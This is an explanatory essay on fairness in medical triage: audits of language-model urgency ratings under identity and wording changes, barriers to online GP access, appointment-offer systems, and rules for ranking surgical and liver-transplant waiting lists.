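They counted moves towards less and more urgent levels separately. These are the results for six of the nine remaining models when the added phrase concerned race or language:

| Model | No change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 89.5% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 59.5% | 31.3% | 9.1% |
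| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2% | 21.3% | 31.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 28.3% | 27.4% | 44.3% |

Neither size nor medical training kept a model's urgency ratings stable when phrases were added to the child's description. The unstable models included GPT-OSS-120B, which is far larger than Qwen2.5-7B, and the MedGemma models, which are designed for medicine. With MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, more than half of the added phrases changed the child's rating by two levels or more.

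These figures compare a note that has an extra phrase with a note that has none, and any extra phrase can change a model's urgency rating. Comparing two phrases with each other is a better test of bias. With the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, a phrase stating that the child had stable housing lowered urgency in 18.2% of cases and raised it in 0.6%. A phrase about homelessness lowered it in about 2.6% and raised it in 15.6%. Needing an interpreter also raised urgency more often than speaking English did. The children this model deprioritised were therefore often the better-off ones, which is still unfair if their symptoms are the same as other children's.

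Nurses face pressure to downgrade patients when a department is full, and one result for the fine-tuned model looks similar. The model lowered urgency in 10.5% of cases after a phrase about a busy night or weekend, compared with 6.5% after one about a weekday. However, it lowered urgency less often after a phrase describing the department as overcrowded (6.0%) than after one describing it as quiet (9.9%), so it doesn't seem to ration care consistently.

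Zhang tested 32 pairs of contrasting phrases on gpt-4o-mini, using 220 emergency visits. The two phrases produced significantly different average triage levels for three-quarters of the pairs. Some topics moved the level in the same direction however Zhang framed them, which suggests that mentioning the topic was enough to change the level. Zhang reports average shifts and does not count undertriage and overtriage separately.

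Arriving by ambulance raised the assigned urgency, and in the hospital's records white patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients with the same acuity. A model could therefore favour white patients without using race. But Zhang's ambulance phrase also mentioned a delay in getting transport, and the phrase paired with it described a patient who had recognised his symptoms promptly, so both contained hints about the illness. Several other phrases, such as one about fear of a violent partner, could also properly affect a triage decision.

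### The Nature Medicine study

The best-known study of this kind appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, and recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

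*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, the preprint by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), used half as many cases and gives figures for individual models. The nine models included GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Qwen-2. The researchers queried the commercial models in September 2024. The effects on triage were the smallest they measured, and only two models showed a significant difference in urgency. Across all nine, labels such as Black, homeless or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 15 to 18 extra "urgent" answers per 1,000.

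The question offered only "urgent" and "non-urgent" as answers, so it couldn't detect a move from level 2 to level 3. A more urgent rating also doesn't always help the patient. GPT-4o's score for recommending a mental health assessment was 73.3% higher for homeless patients than for the same cases without a label, but seeing a psychiatrist first wouldn't help a homeless man with chest pain.

### Hesitant and vivid wording

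The way a patient writes can also change a model's recommendation. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patient messages without removing clinical facts. They added typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology, and uncertain wording to represent those with health anxiety. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that four models recommended that patients manage their condition at home 7 to 9% more often, across all nine kinds of edit. Slang and dramatic language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients, even when the messages had no gender cues.

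In contrast, the follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians and found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Edits often made this worse. The two studies used different models and cases, so a clinic can't assume that hesitant patients will always rank too low, or correct their ranking with a fixed adjustment.

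The edits in the second study were slight. One changed a patient's statement that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes to say that they "really sometimes hurt". To exclude edits that changed the medical meaning, the researchers looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same answer to both versions. The models' accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed.

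That comparison makes the physicians look steadier than they were, because it leaves out the cases where their majority answer changed. In the full set, gender edits lowered their accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any question. Their accuracy on vividly worded messages was up to 7.6 points below their overall baseline, although those messages came from harder sets of cases. Physicians seem less affected by wording than most of these models, but still affected.

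The alphabet a patient writes in can change how a model judges urgency. *Script Gap* (2025) describes a message from a patient with stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. A model interpreted the message correctly in both an Indian script and Roman letters, but triaged the two versions differently.

### Chatbots and missing facts

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has no nurse to take their pulse, so the chatbot may lack information it needs to judge urgency. Many tests avoid this problem by supplying all the necessary information. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each message had to contain every fact needed for the right answer. The median message was 564 words long, and few people in a crisis write that much.

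In *CARE-Bench* (2026), models chose the right answer 66.9% of the time when they had enough information and 33.5% when they didn't. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models rely on the first complaint and make too little use of what comes later, so extra facts may not fully make up for a poor first description. If the woman with gallstones begins with "indigestion", mentioning her fever in the third message may not help her much.

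Researchers still disagree about how often chatbots miss emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined an earlier study's high rate of emergency undertriage and found that the rate depended on the test's format. The researchers reproduced a rate of that size, 50%, by posing the questions in patients' language, letting models answer in prose, and counting as a miss advice to be seen the same day or to go to an emergency department if symptoms worsen. Many clinicians would call that advice reasonable.

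Some of the variation came from differences between the cases. Every model recognised a dangerous complication of diabetes when the case included laboratory results. Every model rated an asthma attack described only by its symptoms as less than an emergency, though a clinician who checked the cases considered the lower rating defensible. If this pattern holds more widely, patients who can quote a test result will get more urgent advice than those who can only describe their symptoms.

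### Attempts to reduce the shifts

Hiding a patient's identity is the simplest remedy. In Young and Matthews' audit, it made Gemini almost perfectly consistent, with little loss of agreement with nurses. But their version also hid age, which a triage nurse needs to know. When they hid only name and gender, DeepSeek still gave women a lower urgency rating 1.25 times as often as men. Hiding a name also doesn't address differences in how patients word their descriptions.

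Instructions to be fair had mixed results. Telling models to use only clinical facts reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10, but left DeepSeek's at 2.12. With Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, the share of pairs with different levels rose to more than a third. Asking models to reason step by step was worse. Gemini then put 93% of patients at level 1, which makes the levels useless for ordering a queue.

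Extra training on triage cases looks more promising. Aljohani and colleagues' fine-tuned model changed its answer after about 5% of added phrases, compared with 16% for the original. It still responded to important new information, and moved every child to a more urgent level, as it should, when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure. However, it had learned partly from levels that nurses assigned, so it may consistently repeat their errors. Its answers were also steady on 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook, but its training had included 245 cases of that kind, and if they were the same ones, this test adds little evidence.

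Giving a model the local triage rules can improve its accuracy. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, built a system that looks up the relevant Hong Kong guidelines and similar past cases before DeepSeek-V3 assigns a triage level. In 236 real cases, overtriage fell from 28.8% to 12.7% and undertriage stayed below 2%. Patients who would have waited behind overtriaged cases should be seen sooner, but the published results don't show whether the gain was equal for different groups.

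It is hard to judge whether newer models are fairer, because none of these identity audits compares successive versions of one company's models, and none includes the most capable models on sale in late 2026. Those models may well be more consistent, but a hospital would still have to test the one it buys, since models from the same year behaved so differently.

### Fluency as a ground for priority

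Basu (2026) argues in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that sorting patients is legitimate only if it tracks need. He worries that software will judge need by how well patients describe their illness in language it recognises. A retired nurse who types "right upper quadrant pain with fever" would then be seen before a cleaner who types that she feels "just off", though both have an infected gallbladder.

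One reply is that human triage also rewards fluency. Racial gaps in nurse triage are widest for symptoms that patients have to describe, and confident patients find it easier to persuade a receptionist. On this view, language models continue an old unfairness but might reduce it, because they can work in many languages and don't get impatient.

The reply is right about history but overlooks the other information a nurse has. Young and Matthews say their vignettes lacked details such as the patient's general appearance, her breathing and whether she could walk. A nurse can see that the cleaner is sweating and holding her side. If a model has only her message, poor wording puts her at a greater disadvantage than it would at a triage desk. Software can reduce some of that disadvantage by asking about fever, vomiting and where the pain is before it assigns a level, but it has to recognise when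 a message contains too little information to judge, which *CARE-Bench* suggests current models often fail to do.

Developers could test directly whether a patient's wording affects the urgency level a model assigns. They could collect messages from people who differ in education, first language and confidence, have clinicians examine each person to establish how urgent the illness is, and compare the levels the model gives to equally ill people who describe their illness in their own words. This would cost far more than swapping names in a file, but it would capture differences in wording that name swaps miss.

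## Online and app-based triage and the patients who do not reach it

Even software that judged every message correctly, however the patient worded it, could rank only the messages it received. Access, which means getting a request to the person or program that decides how urgent it is, comes before ranking. A patient whose request does not get that far has no place in the queue.

Suppose a practice has two groups of patients, and 50 people in each need a same-day appointment this week. In the first group 45 of them send an online request, and in the second 30 do. The software gives all 75 a same-day appointment, so anyone who checks its decisions will find no undertriage in either group. But the other 5 people in the first group and 20 in the second go without an appointment, and the software has no record of them.

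### Where patients drop out

Small losses at each step add up. If an online request takes six steps, and 95% of the patients who reach each step complete it, only 74% complete all six.

Sinnott, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of access to general practice in England*, interviewed 41 patients and carers and 29 practice staff between July and October 2023. Some patients had no suitable device or couldn't use the one they had. One patient reported making mistakes in apps because of poor hand-eye coordination, severe astigmatism and a small screen. Some practices offered few alternatives. An administrator said that her practice accepted phone requests only from "truly housebound people", and that everyone else had to use the app or a paper slip.

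Demos' *Fair Access to Healthcare in a Digital World* (2026) estimates that in London alone, about 270,000 people have no internet connection and another two million have very limited digital engagement.

Even patients with a phone and an internet connection may need an account. Ganeshan, Liu and colleagues report in *An Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Self-Rescheduling Tool to Improve Patient Access* that about 11% of adult outpatients at UCSF, the San Francisco health system, were not enrolled in the online portal in January 2022.

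Patients then have to fill in a form, usually in English. *Digital triage in GP*, a blog post by Watkins, a trainee GP, describes a practice whose forms were long and asked irrelevant questions, such as whether a toddler smoked. The practice exempted people who had dyslexia, needed an interpreter or had no internet access, but some of them still got repeated requests to fill in the form. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) mentions forms that time out and questions that follow no sensible order, problems that also affect confident users.

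After a patient sends the form, the practice may reply by text or email, or ring back at a time it chooses. Patients in Sinnott and colleagues' study who struggled with such messages missed appointments and treatment. The second practice where Watkins worked gave out appointments first come, first served. It opened online booking at midnight and its phone lines at 8am, so patients who could book online had an eight-hour start on those who could only phone.

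Interviews can show how people drop out but not how many do, and these interviews took place before the newest AI tools arrived. Sinnott and colleagues conclude that moving access online is likely to increase inequities. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a systematic review that partly supports this conclusion. It found that younger, richer and better-educated people used internet consultations more, but did not determine whether the difference affected anyone's health.

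### The Sussex trial

The trial behind the NHS App's national rollout took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, which has 23,000 patients across four rural sites. NHS England reported that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while patient satisfaction held steady. If that is right, the app may have helped people who never used it, because those who still phoned had fewer callers ahead of them.

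But Pulse Today's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether requests moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. The missing callers may have used the app, phoned later in the day or given up.

Callers can be worse off even when the phone queue gets shorter. Suppose 100 patients phone at 8am for 60 same-day appointments, so each has a 60% chance of getting one. If 29 of them instead book through an app before the lines open, the phone queue is 29% shorter, but the remaining 71 callers are competing for 31 appointments and their chance falls to 44%. Their chance stays at 60% or above only if the app sends at least 12 of the 29 elsewhere, such as to a pharmacy.

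That example assumes that requests are handled first come, first served. A practice avoids the problem if it ranks phone and online requests together by urgency, and the NHS tool could support this because it can pass patients' answers to clinicians. Whether requests in Sussex were handled in order of arrival or by urgency matters more to patients without the app than the 29% figure does. These patients may remain a large group, since only 49% of the public said they would be willing to use the new feature in a Health Foundation survey cited by Pulse Today.

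Rapid Health's figures for its own Smart Triage have a similar gap. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* gives an average wait of 3 days, down from 11, and 47% fewer phone calls at peak hours. Those are large improvements, but the average wait includes only patients who got an appointment.

### Accuracy among those who got through

One preprint, *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage*, tested AI triage on real requests to British general practice. It compared the urgency ratings of a tool called Visiba Triage with those of GPs for 649 patients who asked for a same-day appointment between January and June 2024. The ratings, on an eight-level scale, matched in 83.7% of cases. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.69.

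When the tool was wrong, it usually rated requests as too urgent. GPs did not reclassify any request it had rated non-urgent as an emergency. This is encouraging, but 649 patients are too few to rule out a rare and dangerous error. Even if the tool had rated all of them non-urgent, finding no missed emergencies would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 200.

Patients aged 60 or over were less satisfied, and their odds of giving a higher rating were about a quarter of other patients' odds. If 80% of younger patients rated the tool as good, for example, about 50% of older patients would. Low satisfaction may mean that some older patients will put off asking for help next time, even if the tool ranked them correctly, and a comparison of urgency ratings wouldn't show that.

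Most of the participants were women and most were white, so the study provides little evidence about ethnic minorities. There is little other evidence. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI triage, 19 of which used patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care but relied on written cases or interviews. Few studies anywhere break down accuracy by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation, and almost none do so by two of these at once. Nobody yet knows whether AI triage in English general practice undertriages some groups more than others.

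### The Patchs study and the Oxford evaluation

The University of Manchester is running a four-year study that could answer that question for one product. Patchs is an online consultation system whose AI triage a practice can switch on or off. TrialX's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* describes four stages:

- The researchers examine past requests at practices with the AI off, to learn how staff triage patients and where delays arise.
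- They build new models of four kinds, from simple regression to a large language model, and test each across different regions.
- They run the best models in the background on new requests at practices with the AI off.
- They install the improved version at practices that already use the AI, and measure how often staff and patients agree with it.

The researchers plan to check at every stage whether the results are fair to patients from different backgrounds. The third stage is the most useful for this because staff don't see the model's answer, so any disagreement with it reflects their own judgement.

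Still, the aim is to reproduce clinicians' triage decisions, including any bias in them. The data come from patients who submitted a request, so the study can show whether Patchs sorts requests fairly, but it will reveal little about people who never sent one. TrialX listed the study as recruiting in May 2026.

The Oxford evaluation, run with the research institute RAND Europe, looks more directly at access. Shaw and colleagues plan to interview patients, staff and other experts, shadow practice staff as they handle requests, and hold workshops on what good AI triage would look like. They draw on "digital candidacy", a theory about how people come to see themselves as entitled to care and manage to ask for it online. The work should take nine months and finish by the end of January 2027.

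Shaw and colleagues designed the evaluation to improve the tools and the policy around them while both are still changing. It may well reveal unnoticed barriers, but it isn't designed to count the people those barriers stop.

Settling this question would require a study that starts from patients rather than requests. Researchers could identify all patients registered with a few hundred practices who went into hospital with a condition that a GP might have caught earlier. They could then check who had contacted the practice beforehand, by what route, and how long they had waited. The records would not show failed attempts to make contact, so the researchers would also have to ask the patients.

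### Freed appointments and quick replies

Who gets a cancelled appointment also depends on messages. Staff used to fill these slots by phoning people on the waiting list. Fast Pass, a feature of Epic's records system, fills them automatically. Patients opt in through the portal. When a slot opens, the system sends a text or email in the evening, often to more than one patient, and the first to log in and accept gets the slot. The offer expires after 12 hours, and everyone else keeps their original appointment.

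Ganeshan and colleagues analysed 60,478 offers of earlier appointments at UCSF between June 2022 and March 2023. Patients accepted 11% of them, which filled about 30% of the available slots. Those who attended saw a clinician a median of 14 days sooner. The published counts also show what share of offers speakers of each language accepted.

| Patient's main language | Offers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
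| English | 57,294 | 11.3% |
| Spanish | 745 | 9.1% |
| Chinese | 1,186 | 6.4% |
| Other | 1,253 | 7.7% |

After adjustment for age, ethnicity, insurance and type of visit, Chinese speakers had 38% lower odds of accepting than English speakers, and speakers of languages grouped as "other" had 29% lower odds. The difference for Spanish speakers could be due to chance. Patients aged 65 or over had 14% lower odds than those under 40. The researchers conclude that the patients who accepted were older, but their figures show the opposite.

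Race made less difference than language. The odds for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients did not differ significantly from those for white patients, but patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" or unknown had 16% lower odds. Insurance type made no clear difference.

The table leaves out patients who were excluded before offers were sent. Patients could receive an offer only if they had a portal account and had opted in. English speakers received 95% of the offers, but only a comparison with the languages of everyone on UCSF's waiting lists would show how many speakers of other languages had already been excluded.

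Fast Pass does not move any patient's appointment later, and whoever accepts an earlier slot frees a later one. If the earlier slot would otherwise have stayed empty, nobody loses. But if staff would otherwise have phoned the patients with the most urgent problems, some of those patients lose priority. A man with a suspicious lump who reads the message at breakfast may find that someone due for a routine check took the slot the night before.

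The system could instead collect replies until the deadline and give the slot to the most urgent patient who wanted it. This would help only when two or more people accept, and most slots at UCSF went unclaimed. More patients probably missed out because they never answered than because they answered second. Phoning people who haven't replied, with an interpreter where necessary, might do more good than changing how slots are assigned. Ganeshan and colleagues suggest contacting patients in several languages and offering earlier appointments by clinical urgency.

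### The case for online access

Phone booking is not a fair alternative. An 8am queue favours people who are free to wait on hold then, which excludes many bus drivers, teachers and parents on the school run. Appointments also go to whoever gets through first, however ill they are. Patients and staff told Sinnott and colleagues that the old first-come phone systems limited how many people got through and were sometimes unsafe. At the practice Watkins describes, some patients phoned for days and found every appointment taken.

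NHS England (2026) reports that patients' experience of getting GP care has improved for two years, and credits better phone systems, online services and the app. This is a national average and can't separate the effects of the three, but it suggests that online access has not made things worse for most people.

The best evidence that software can bring in people a service has been missing comes from NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England and accepts self-referrals. Habicht and colleagues studied Limbic, an AI chatbot that guides people through self-referral, in nearly 130,000 patients. *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), an independent commentary in Nature Medicine, reports that self-referrals rose by 15% with the chatbot, compared with 6% with an ordinary web form. The rise with the chatbot was 29% among people from ethnic minorities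 and 179% among non-binary people.

A service that had 1,000 self-referrals before would have 1,150 with the chatbot and 1,060 with the form. The percentage rise among ethnic minorities was nearly twice the average, so they made up a larger share of self-referrals than before. The percentage rise among non-binary people looks dramatic probably because it started from a small number.

Some users said they felt less judged because no human was involved. Sin notes that the web form had no human either, and suggests that encouraging prompts kept people going through a long list of difficult questions. This fits what patients dislike about GP forms, and a better form can keep people who would give up on a bad one.

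Patients avoiding their GP may affect who reaches care as much as the chatbot does. *How can we successfully recruit depressed people?* reports that in a depression trial that took self-referrals and did not involve AI, 36% of Black participants and 40% of Asian participants had not consulted a GP, compared with 20% of white participants. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, the human gatekeeper was a barrier for bisexual and gender minority participants, who preferred self-referral because it felt anonymous and spared them from judgement.

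The chatbot results compare two online routes, so they can't show what happens to people who use neither. Sin names people with severe symptoms, people in poverty and people without the skills or means to go online, groups that are also more likely to need treatment. A referral also doesn't guarantee treatment. *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos* reports that 1.8 million people had a referral to Talking Therapies in 2023, 1.2 million attended a first session and fewer than 700,000 attended a second. If the number of therapists stays the same, extra referrals may only lengthen the wait.

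In *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, allows services to use Limbic and a rival, Wysa, for three years while the companies collect more evidence. Most of the existing evidence came from the companies or from researchers affiliated with them. The committee accepted that Limbic had increased referrals from under-represented groups. It also heard that chatbots may misunderstand people whose first language isn't English, and that people facing domestic violence may avoid digital services in case someone sees what they write.

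NICE expects few people to be disadvantaged, provided that services keep several ways to refer. That condition is easier to meet for talking therapies, where a referral by letter can wait a few days, than for same-day GP appointments. These may have gone by the time a caller gets through, so a phone line helps only if callers have a reasonable chance of getting one.

At the first practice in Watkins's account, when patients couldn't complete the form, receptionists filled in a shorter version over the phone. A doctor triaged it in the same queue as the online requests, although with fewer details to go on. This arrangement also takes up staff time, and Sinnott and colleagues found that running phone and online systems side by side could overwhelm a practice.

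## Benefit, waiting time and disadvantage as grounds for priority on a waiting list

The woman with gallstones has got past the online form, the clinic and the emergency department, and is now on a surgical waiting list. Software can estimate how ill each patient on that list is, or how much an operation would help them, but it can't settle which of the two should determine who goes first.

### Four grounds for going first

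People who favour putting the greatest need first argue that a health service exists to help the ill, and that the sickest are least able to wait. In *The ethics of factoring equity into clinical priority-setting*, a briefing for New Zealand's health service, Jonas and Wensley (2024) start from an obligation to provide for health needs. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that ranking a transplant list by need aims to keep deaths among those waiting as low as possible. But the sickest patient may gain little, and may die soon after an operation that would have given someone else 20 more years of life.

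The argument for prioritising by expected benefit is that a donated liver or an hour of operating time can go to only one person, so it should go where it adds the most life or health. A patient has no claim to surgery that can't help her, however ill she is. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* points out that policymakers have found this principle hard to apply, partly because survival after complex treatment is difficult to predict. The principle also tends to count against people with a second illness, since they often gain fewer healthy years from the same operation.

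First come, first served gives every patient an equal claim and spares the hospital from comparing the value of patients' lives. In *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring*, Powers, McGree and colleagues (2023) criticise scores that omit waiting time, because patients with low scores may have to get worse before anyone treats them. A common problem with counting waiting time is that the clock starts only when a surgeon adds the patient to the list, so someone who spent a year trying to get a referral gets no credit for that year.

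That lost year is the basis of the argument from disadvantage. If poverty, distance or discrimination makes some groups reach the list later and sicker, a rule that ignores this perpetuates the earlier delay. A hospital can correct for it with an equity weight, which explicitly raises a patient's priority score if they belong to a group with worse health or access. Opponents reply that this judges individuals by their group's average.

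Many people want to combine these grounds, though the patients who are worst off may not be those who can benefit most. *Patient prioritisation methods to shorten waiting times for elective surgery* (Rathnayake, Clarke and Jayasinghe, 2021) describes Selvaggi's Swedish review of plastic surgery, which concludes that good policies should identify both groups.

### Three patients under four rules

Suppose a surgeon has one free slot tomorrow and three patients who could use it. One of them, a man with a narrowed bowel, also has severe lung disease, so the operation would give him less time in good health than it would give the others.

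| | Woman with gallstones | Man with a narrowed bowel | Man with a hernia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Severe attacks of pain | Could get worse quickly | Mild discomfort |
| Healthy years gained from surgery | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Days on the list | 40 | 25 | 140 |
| Earlier delay caused by poor access | None | 3 months | 12 months |
| **Place in the queue by need** | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| **By expected benefit** | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
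| **By time on the list** | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| **By disadvantage** | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The four rules put the patients in four different orders, and each patient comes first under at least one rule and last under at least one other. None of the rules depends on how long the operation takes, which matters only to a hospital that also wants to raise throughput.

### Urgency multiplied by waiting time

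Some hospitals combine need and waiting time in one score. Valente, Testi and colleagues (2009), in *A model to prioritize access to elective surgery*, tested a system of this kind, called SWALIS (Surgical Waiting List Info System), at a large public hospital in Genoa. A surgeon puts each patient in one of five urgency classes, and each class has a maximum wait. The patient then gains points every day at a rate that depends on the class:

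points = days waited × (360 ÷ maximum wait in days)

| Class | Patient's condition | Maximum wait | Points per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Disease clearly progressing fast, so that delay affects the outcome | 8 days | 45 |
| A2 | Disease that could progress in this way | 30 days | 12 |
| B | Severe pain or disability, without fast progression | 60 days | 6 |
| C | Mild pain or disability, without fast progression | 180 days | 2 |
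| D | No pain, disability or fast progression | 360 days | 1 |

Patients in every class reach 360 points on the day their maximum wait runs out. Ranking by points is therefore the same as ranking patients by the share of their maximum wait they have used up.

The man with the narrowed bowel, in class A2, has 300 points after 25 days. The man with the hernia, in class C, has 280 after 140 days, and the woman with gallstones, in class B, has 240 after 40 days. This order differs from all four in the table. The order also changes over time. If none of them has surgery in the next ten days, the woman will draw level with the man with the hernia at 300 points, and then overtake him.

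Every patient eventually reaches the top of the list because newcomers start at zero. Anyone treated within the maximum wait for their class leaves the list with no more than 360 points, so a class D patient who has waited 361 days is ahead of all of them. This prevents the endless wait that can occur when a doctor always takes the shortest visit first. It assumes that the hospital operates on about as many people as join the list. If the hospital falls behind for long, waits in every class exceed the maximum.

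The formula doesn't add operating time. Valente and colleagues followed 2,406 registrations at one surgical unit between 2004 and 2007. With beds and theatre time held constant, they found no trend in the length of the list or the average wait. The study had no control group because the hospital's ethics committee rejected a controlled trial for legal reasons.

Strict use of the formula should also mean that patients in every class wait roughly the same share of their class's maximum. In practice, the average wait was about 39 days in class A2, where the maximum was 30, 70 days in class B, where it was 60, and 162 days in class C, where it was 180. The less urgent patients therefore did better than the formula was meant to allow, and Valente and colleagues think stricter use would have improved the results. Surgeons could also get around the formula by moving a patient from class C to class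 B, which triples her daily points. The researchers believe some did this, although surgeons met every three months to compare their decisions.

Giving more weight to time on the list makes urgent patients wait longer. Powers and colleagues simulated a more detailed score of this type for an Australian hospital. The average wait fell from 364 days to 331 for the least urgent patients but rose from 25 to 28 for the most urgent. The overall average was about 72 days with or without the score. At least a quarter of the most urgent patients waited 33 days or more under the score, although their recommended maximum was 30.

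Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that staff follow it. Rathnayake and colleagues cite a Spanish study of knee replacements in which the order of operations hardly differed from first come, first served despite a priority score. They also cite an Australian study in which a guideline failed to make doctors prioritise consistently by clinical need.

### Fewer deaths and longer waits for heart valves

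SWALIS gives less urgent patients a guarantee, but a hospital that cares only about preventing deaths might make them wait much longer. *Wait-times benchmarks for risk-based prioritization in transcatheter aortic valve implantation* (Miranda, Austin and colleagues, 2024) estimated what each policy would achieve for people in Ontario who need a new heart valve fitted through a catheter instead of by open surgery.

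They simulated 50,000 patients and sorted them by their predicted risk of dying or going into hospital while waiting. Capacity was fixed, so the average wait had to stay at 12.5 weeks under every rule. These are the best results for each way of dividing the patients:

| Rule | Deaths per 1,000 patients while waiting | Wait of the low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 36 | 12.5 weeks, like everyone else |
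| Top 30% by risk wait 3 weeks | 29 | 16.6 weeks |
| Top 30% wait 3 weeks, next 30% wait 5 weeks | 25 | 25 weeks |
| Top third wait 3 weeks, next third wait 5 weeks | 24 | 29.5 weeks |

The death counts include low-risk patients, so their longer waits did not cancel out the lives saved among the others. That is a strong argument for ranking by risk. But Miranda and colleagues point out that fairness can also mean an equal opportunity for treatment. A rule that makes one group wait 25 weeks and another 3 is hard to reconcile with that. Low-risk patients have a severely narrowed valve too, and some will deteriorate while they wait.

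The researchers recommend a compromise in which the 20% of patients at highest risk would wait up to 3 weeks, the next 10% up to 7 weeks and everyone else up to 16. They took the 16-week limit from Canadian clinical guidance, because a simulation can be used to estimate how many deaths a limit would lead to but not to decide how many are acceptable. For example, going from the second row of the table to the third would prevent another 4 deaths per 1,000 patients and lengthen the low-risk wait by about 8 weeks.

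A real hospital should expect a smaller gain because real predictions are sometimes wrong, whereas the simulation sorted people by the same risks it used to generate their deaths and hospital stays.

### The UK liver score

Allocating livers by expected benefit is difficult because a patient who isn't chosen may die before another suitable organ arrives. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, began offering livers from donors who had died of brain injuries to named patients across the country. These livers make up about half of all those donated. A few groups get priority, including people whose liver has suddenly failed. For most other adults, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

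According to the British Liver Trust, the program estimates the patient's chance of being alive in five years with this liver, then subtracts the chance without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the offer. The calculation also uses the donor's details, so the order changes with every liver. Time on the list doesn't count for most patients.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has a 70% chance of living five years without a liver transplant and a 90% chance with one. For a 60-year-old man, the chances are 35% and 80%. His benefit is 45 percentage points and hers is 20, so he gets the liver under a rule based on benefit. He would also get it under a rule based on need, since he is more likely to die without it. She would get it under a rule based only on survival after the operation.

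The NHS considered all three rules before it chose benefit. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, simulations had shown that allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population.

Results since then are less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. Before the scheme, the figure was 10% to 11%. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted both surgery and the scheme during this period, so the comparison can't show how much of any difference came from the score.

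Patients and health workers have praised the scheme and raised concerns about it. A prominent criticism is that the score ranks some younger patients and some people with liver cancer too low.

The five-year limit could do this to younger patients. If the 30-year-old in the example would gain an average of 25 years of life from the liver and the 60-year-old would gain 10, the score still puts the 60-year-old first, because nothing after the fifth year counts. The British Liver Trust describes the scheme's goal as giving livers to those who would gain the most extra days of life. Five-year survival is only a proxy for that, and it gets worse the longer the patient could live. The usual defence would be that the younger patient can wait for another liver and the older one probably can't, but that works only if she is offered one before she becomes too ill for surgery.

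For people with cancer, the danger is an error in the estimate of survival without a transplant. If a patient's true chances of survival are 40% without a transplant and 80% with one, the benefit is 40 points. If the program estimates the chance without a transplant at 60%, the calculated benefit falls to 20 points. Such an error is plausible because records contain little direct evidence of how long these patients live without a transplant, since many received one and others left the list when their tumours grew.

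Ranking some cancer patients lower may be justified, though. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues for scoring both groups with one model, partly because under American rules patients with this cancer have had shorter waits and lower death rates than others.

In the monitoring figures, patients with liver cancer made up about 18% of adults joining the list for non-emergency transplants, but only 4 of the 69 patients who received 11 or more named offers. This may reflect lower scores, but it could also be because surgeons accepted earlier offers on their behalf.

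NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the scheme several times. It updated the survival estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit, which the British Liver Trust describes in its later guide to a full review of the scheme. That review was due to report by summer 2025.

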